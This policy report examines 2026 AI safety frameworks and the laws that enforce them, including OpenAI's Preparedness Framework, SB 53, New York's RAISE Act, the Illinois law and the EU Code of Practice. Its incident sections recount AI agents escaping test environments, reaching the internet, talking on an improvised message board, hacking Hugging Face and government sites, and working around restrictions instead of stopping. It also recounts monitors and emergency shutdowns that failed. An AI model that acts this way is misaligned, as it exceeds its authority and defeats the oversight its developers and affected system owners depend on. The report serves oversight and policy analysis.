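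Expiry dates are useful for exceptions. If a company lowers a safeguard because of a competitor, the old requirement should return after, say, six months unless the company renews the exception and gives new reasons. A whole framework should not expire with nothing to replace it. Neither Anthropic's rule on policy changes nor OpenAI's clause on rivals contains an expiry date. The closest Anthropic has come is a promise in version 2.1 to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, but under that promise the existing thresholds stay in force if nobody acts.

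A framework should also cover promises that executives make elsewhere. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period appears in his essay but not in the policy, so the company could shorten or abandon it without board approval or a changelog entry. The framework could require the company to add any such promise within 60 days or explain publicly why it has not.

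## What companies did when their rules applied

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the strictest clause of its Preparedness Framework for the first time, while also dealing with models that had broken out of its test environments. It paused work several times between July and October. The framework called for one of those pauses, and the company improvised the others.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | What the Preparedness Framework required |
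|---|---|---|
| July 19–21 | Stopped the tests behind the Hugging Face breach | A review of safeguards that seem not to work, but no stop |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | No pause for models below Critical |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
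| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra with limits on hacking | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A review, as in July |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No pass mark for alignment |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | The same as for GPT-6 Astra |

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to May, when the company began training research models it did not intend to release. Late that month, an internal team saw that agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were reaching the internet, and that one was using a message board agents had improvised. OpenAI had meant to prevent both.

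The leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant this was. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8, agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

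OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had just described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The Preparedness Framework hardly covered any of this. It applies mainly to the deployment of models that OpenAI plans to release and of internal agents that substantially extend the frontier. OpenAI can also choose to apply it during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. At that level, the framework requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. A test of a research model isn't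 clearly a deployment.

The framework's rules made the tests riskier in one respect. They call for thorough elicitation, using a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, but no rule required stronger containment to match. OpenAI did not monitor these tests, though it already monitored many training runs and most internal coding. Monitoring them would not have made the models look any less capable. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be slightly generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident.

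The framework's entry on High cyber capability had already warned that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. But the framework does not require the company to stop work when it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working. The company must check the evidence and review the safeguards, and the work may continue in the meantime. The team's observation in late May was such evidence. A rule that suspended the tests until somebody had explained it might well have prevented the breach.

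The design of the test contributed too. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck kept looking for other ways to get the answer. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It would also have helped on July 5 to have clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which OpenAI is now writing.

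Tests that a company outsources need the same rules. OpenAI later disclosed that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, had run hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be offline. A configuration mistake had left it connected to the public internet.

### The two-week pause

After the July alert, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and made this public on August 18.

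Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing development of a Critical model, and quoted OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure.

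The dates support the second account. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the start of the pause in July. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August 6, so the rule on Critical models cannot have triggered the pause. The company decided separately to stop, and it was right to, since the framework would have let it continue training. However, no rule determines when an improvised pause ends. OpenAI described its new security requirements in some detail, but outsiders could not tell from the description why two weeks was long enough.

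### The rule for Critical models

On August 7, within a day of reaching the conclusion, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This time a written rule applied, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as required by the framework. The slowdown is the clearest case that year of the framework changing what the company did. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and eleven days later a significant number of those activities were still on hold. The company's new monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

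But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development, and work that met the new controls continued. Whether this complied with the framework depends on the word "specified", because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Taken literally, a company can meet that requirement by writing the standard down, and OpenAI published a list of controls on the day it announced the problem. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI seems to have followed the rule on a lenient reading. Fortune had described the rule as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, and someone who had read that would have expected OpenAI to do more.

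A drafter could avoid this dispute by requiring a halt until the safeguards work and someone outside the project has confirmed that they do. The standard should also be in place before the model exists. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not, so it had to decide what the Critical standard meant when it already had the model and a launch was approaching.

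The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and announced four days later that Astra was indeed Critical. Restarting the run before the announcement looks odd, but it may have made little difference, because the company had been applying its strictest controls to Astra since early August. The lack of any outside check on whether the run met the new requirements is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had set those requirements itself within the previous few weeks.

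### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The framework allows the release of a model with a Critical rating if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did.

The safeguards had to deal with two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI let most users use the model for defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not to create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to the advanced abilities first, and vetted security professionals were to follow through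 a program called Daybreak. The model refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. To limit harmful actions by Astra itself, automated monitors check its reasoning and actions, and stop a task if it seems to be going beyond what the user authorized.

OpenAI published some evidence that these safeguards work. On its set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. The attacker would still have to get past the separate filters and the account monitoring, so the release depended heavily on safeguards that this figure does not measure.

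OpenAI based its test for the second danger on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI could show that Astra had not recognized the set-up as a test.

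The rule set out what OpenAI had to show, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had shown it. The framework contains no minimum refusal rate and no limit on how often a model may attack the systems around it, so readers can't check the decision to release against figures set beforehand. They can see that Astra is much safer than its predecessor by these measures, but not whether it is safe enough.

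OpenAI still had duties under its framework after it released Astra. The framework counts a significant new feature as a new deployment if the existing safety reports no longer fit. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Monitors have more to watch when an agent runs around the clock than when a user chats with the model, so OpenAI was right to treat the original assessment as incomplete.

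### The September pause

By then OpenAI had paused again. On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that, in its safety case for the run, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did detect the contact.

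The response was much worse than the detection. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert should have triggered an automatic shutdown, but the shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand two and a half hours later. If this was the most serious kind of alert, the response took about five times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allowed. The rule was only about a month old and was not part of the framework, but this is the closest to a clear breach in OpenAI's record for these months. The failure also shows why a company should test its emergency stop in drills before relying on it in a safety case.

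OpenAI then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to all use of them with tools. It seems to have decided this on September 25, five days after the escape. Condon reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The evaluator Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report. The timing suggests that bad publicity may have influenced the decision, though the company may just have needed time to investigate.

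The Preparedness Framework did not require the wider pause, but the logic of a safety case did. If one run's case fails because of a gap in the network restrictions, every other run behind the same restrictions has the same problem. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend pausing all affected runs in this situation, but the company published them on September 28, a few days after it had begun the wider pause. If the rule had already been in force, the wider pause would have started on September 20.

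OpenAI handled this pause better than the first in one way, by announcing the conditions for restarting in advance. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and complete further attacks on its own system. When the pause ended on October 1, outsiders still had to take its word that it had met these conditions. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with improvements to alignment, and told the press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

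The company was slower to tell some of the people affected. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Whatever the law requires, a framework should set a deadline for warning the owner of any system that a model has entered, who may have a security flaw to fix.

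### GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and the British test

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Those standards are not in the framework, which treats good alignment as one of several ways to argue that a model will not cause harm by itself. The others include close oversight and restricted permissions, so OpenAI could have argued for releasing the model by promising to watch it more closely. Its decision was stricter than its written rule, but nobody outside the company knows how bad a test result has to be for OpenAI to shelve a model.

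OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and again rated it Critical. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the best outside evidence so far on that rating, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had tested both Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of this kind. AISI says the network has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

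| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is the source of the times and costs, and also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to last much longer. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

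The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results also suggest that the line between High and Critical reflects a real difference in ability, since the model OpenAI had rated High never succeeded. That difference was less clear in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of the firm's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited that result. OpenAI relied more on its own experts, who had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

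The British test has several limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, whereas one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires attacks on many real systems. The result better fits the other definition, which covers a model that is given a general goal and carries out new kinds of attack on a well-defended target.

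The more important limit is that the test measured what the models can do, while OpenAI's permission to release them depended on whether its safeguards were good enough. An outsider has now confirmed OpenAI's assessment of the models' capabilities, but nobody has published a comparable test of the safeguards, in which a skilled team tries to get the same attack out of the public version with the safeguards on. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its launch, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. A framework could require a company to wait for outside results on both the model and its safeguards before it releases anything rated Critical.

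### Anthropic without a cyber threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to release a new model this way. Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold, so nothing in it required the company to limit access. The result was similar to OpenAI's with Astra five months later, though Anthropic had much less written policy to guide the decision.

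This is evidence against relying too much on a framework's text to predict what a company will do. A threshold still helps outsiders judge what the company did. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, outsiders could look up what that meant and ask whether the company had done what it promised. Anthropic's decision in April may have been just as careful, but there was no promise to compare it with, so the company could have decided the opposite without breaking one.

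Both companies had trouble with the tests themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing. Staff had accidentally given the models internet access, so they did not break out of a closed environment. Axios adds that both companies were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

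On October 9, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's policy covers this stage only indirectly. The nearest threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, is meant for systems in heavy use with access to sensitive assets. A model taking a test hardly fits that description, even if the test lets it reach a government website. The company's Risk Reports could discuss such incidents afterwards, but that would not require it to stop the next test. The suspension was therefore Anthropic's own decision, and the company can restore access when it likes.

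A drafter can close this gap by treating a test of dangerous abilities as a step with its own checkpoint. Before the test starts, somebody outside the testing team would confirm that the environment is closed and that monitoring is on. Any unexplained contact with the outside would stop the test until the same person approved a restart. These checks would take little time compared with the weeks of work that OpenAI lost in July and August, and the company could write them without predicting what its next model can do.

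## Enforcement by law

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself whether it had kept its own rules. A legislature can give that decision to someone else without writing the rules itself. It can require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, and penalize them for departing from it. The state's lawyers can then take a company to court for breaking its own framework.

The invented company's rule delayed a launch if 40 percent of volunteers finished a biology trial. If no law required the company to follow its rule, it could launch anyway and answer only to its board and its critics. Under such a law, an attorney general would have to prove only what the rule was, what the result was, and when the company launched, not that the model was dangerous, which a court would find much harder to judge.

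A law can also set the safety standard itself, for example by requiring a regulator's approval before release. Such a law applies equally to companies that have promised very little, but the regulator has to know how safe is safe enough and keep that answer up to date. So far, US states have mostly passed laws that hold companies to their own promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington research center CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws passed so far, argues that mandatory transparency should come first because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

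### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

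Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the revenue test is based on the previous year, a start-up whose revenue went from nothing to $5 billion in 2026 would not need a framework until 2027.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

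- national, international and industry standards;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- safeguards based on the test results;
- review of both before release or extensive internal use;
- outside assessment of the risks and safeguards;
- updates to the framework;
- security of unreleased weights;
- response to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

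The law lists good topics for a framework to cover but sets no minimum for any of them. For example, OpenAI's clause that it "may solicit" outside experts' input describes its approach to outside assessment without committing it to seek any.

The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI promises in its governance framework to publish such changes within 30 days, which the law already requires.

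When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries that the public does not see to the state's Office of Emergency Services, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

### What counts as catastrophic

The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count. The model must also have done one of three things:

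- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second item seems to exclude attacks carried out under human oversight, however great the damage, such as one in which criminals use a model to black out a region but direct it closely at every stage. Yet helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks is one of the two dangers that most companies' own cyber thresholds address. A drafter who copied the legal definition would leave out that danger.

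### An incident that nobody had to report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Hugging Face breach shows how little the four kinds of critical safety incident cover.

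| Kind of incident | Further condition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights | Death or injury results | No theft of weights reported |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury results | Control lost, but nobody hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

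California concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Someone could have argued that it was the fourth kind of reportable incident, because OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and the test they were taking was of hacking ability, not deception. But that person would have had to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

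If a foreign state stole the complete weights of a leading model, this law would also not require the developer to report the theft unless someone died or was injured. Late in the process, the legislature narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis written for the California Legislature. That was a mistake, because warnings are most useful before anyone has been hurt. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

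### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

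An employee can sue a company that retaliates against them for making a report. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees, and any temporary order the court grants stays in force during an appeal.

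A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. Every quarter, it must share all reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This quarterly sharing fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not itself require anyone to tell the board about a complaint.

SB 53 does not include journalists or outside safety organizations among the people an employee may tell. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organization, and SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who did that. The law also leaves out contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill at a late stage. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

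### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A misleading statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

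Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The maximum penalty was $10 million until the late changes, and a draft described in an analysis for the California State Assembly would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Without audits, the state will mostly rely on the company, its staff or the press to reveal violations of a framework.

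### What New York and Illinois changed

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law closely, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that all three laws use the same $500 million revenue threshold. They differ mainly in reporting, penalties and checks on compliance.

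| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Check on compliance | None required | A state oversight office | Yearly independent audit |

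New York's deadline and penalties are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act. New York also exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The geographic limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, because US courts can strike down state laws that burden business in other states too heavily.

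Illinois made the most important change by requiring an independent auditor to check every year that a developer follows its framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in the United States, and another firm, Akerman, points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify compliance. An auditor could ask for the test results, the date of each approval and the names of those who signed it, which would catch most plain breaches. But audits do not begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), a long wait at the current pace of AI progress.

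Illinois developers will report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The attorney general, who can sue a company, will therefore get the information at the same time as the emergency agency. In California, reports go to the emergency office, which may pass them on.

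A company that works nationwide will probably write one framework for all three states, so it will tend to follow the strictest applicable rule. All three laws also let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress has not yet passed any such standards.

### The EU's Code of Practice

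The EU sets general requirements by law and leaves the details to a code of practice. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* contrasts this threshold with the US states' threshold, which is ten times as high.

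Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory has to do six things before it puts a model on the EU market:

1. Write a safety framework and give the full text to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
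3. Test the model and estimate each risk, normally with help from independent evaluators.
4. Compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance, allowing a safety margin.
5. Put safeguards and security in place, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Send the AI Office a report that explains the decision. In some cases the full report may follow up to 15 business days after launch.

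The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code partly shares the weakness of SB 53. But the AI Office can conclude that the criteria or safeguards are too weak to satisfy the act, even if the company followed its own framework exactly.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require further safeguards, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the August 2026 start of these powers.

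Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show by other means how it does so.

Signatories to the Code must also report incidents sooner than California requires, and must report more kinds of them. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One difficulty is that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. European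 law is therefore weaker at the steps where OpenAI's worst incidents took place than it is at release.

### What a breach costs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in enough in under eight minutes to pay SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

A better comparison is with what the company would gain by breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever the gain *G* is greater than *p*(*F* + *C*), where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the fine and *C* is the other costs of being caught. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue, or $9.2 million a day, and a rule in the framework would delay its launch. The table shows how long the delay would have to be before breaking the rule paid, if *C* is zero.

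| Maximum fine | If the company is sure to be caught | If the chance is one in five |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 2.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| $3 million (Illinois, later violations) | 7.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | 26 hours | 5.2 hours |
| $2.04 billion (EU, 3 percent of $68 billion) | 221 days | 44 days |

These figures treat all delayed revenue as lost profit, which understates how strongly the fines deter violations. If only a tenth of that revenue were lost profit, each fine would match a delay ten times as long. California's fine would then exceed the profit lost in a delay of about a day, but rules in safety frameworks often cause delays of weeks. The state could also count several violations, but SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that sells a model for 30 days without a required safeguard breaks the law once or 30 times.

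The EU row assumes a full year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. When a company grows this fast, a fine based on the previous year's turnover is smaller relative to its current revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion.

SB 53's fine alone therefore gives a leading company almost no financial reason to keep its framework. The reason has to come from *C*, the other costs:

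- **Investigation.** The state can demand internal documents, which may reveal worse problems than the original breach.
- **Court orders.** Under other laws, a judge can order a company to change its practices, and a ban on some kinds of testing could cost far more than any fine.
- **Other lawsuits.** SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so injured people could cite a broken framework as evidence of carelessness. Investors could sue if the company misled them about its compliance.
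- **Trust.** Business customers, insurers and skilled staff may leave, and legislators may write stricter rules.

Most of these costs depend on the breach becoming public. Publication, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection raise *p*. They also raise *C*, because a company that gets caught has usually broken a public promise. Increasing the fine tenfold would help, but less than making breaches easy to discover.

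### California's suit against OpenAI

The main enforcement action so far relies on laws much older than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

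The complaint combines the two approaches to enforcement. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments while failing to comply with its own internal policies. It also argues that testing such models without adequate safeguards harms the public, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. According to Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" in the suit.

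The state objects that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments, but the company's Preparedness Framework calls for tests on versions that almost never refuse requests. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still be sued if the framework requires dangerous tests without equally strong containment.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (summarized in Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed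 reports and strengthened its safeguards (reported in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California's supreme court counted violations by the number of people who had received a false statement. By that method, 100,000 misled customers would bring the maximum to $250 million for each defendant. The state also wants the company to surrender profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither, which may be one reason the state used the older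 laws.

### Whether the law rewards vague texts

If the law penalizes a company for departing from its own framework, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. Violations can be identified when a framework specifies "40 percent" or "two weeks of attack by an outside team", but a company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" can defend almost anything it does. The law could therefore make frameworks worse than they were when companies wrote them voluntarily.

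In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also act by themselves over long periods. The ambiguity helped the company, whoever was right. The governance framework that OpenAI published for California three months later leaves out the company's stricter rule on developing Critical models.

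However, frameworks were vague before any law applied to them. Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" and xAI's thresholds that it "may utilize" come from voluntary policies, so legal risk cannot be the only cause of the vague wording.

Supporters of laws like SB 53 reply that a company that weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, so critics and customers can see it. They add that the ban on misleading statements also covers what executives claim elsewhere, so a vague framework doesn't protect a company that boasts about strict controls. In their view, an attorney general could also argue that a framework without real thresholds fails to describe how the company defines them, and therefore doesn't comply with the law.

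The first two replies are sound but limited. They deter companies from weakening or overselling a framework, but do nothing about one that was vague from the start. The third is untested, and a court might well accept a loose description because the law doesn't require a more exact one.

Legislators could fix much of this by setting a minimum level of detail while leaving the content to the company. For each threshold, the framework would have to name the test, the result that triggers action, the action, the deadline and the person who decides. A company could still choose a weak threshold, but everyone would know what it was. Auditors could also report any clause they found impossible to check. Lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches of specific rules would make it less risky to write precise ones.

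### Proposals for stronger law

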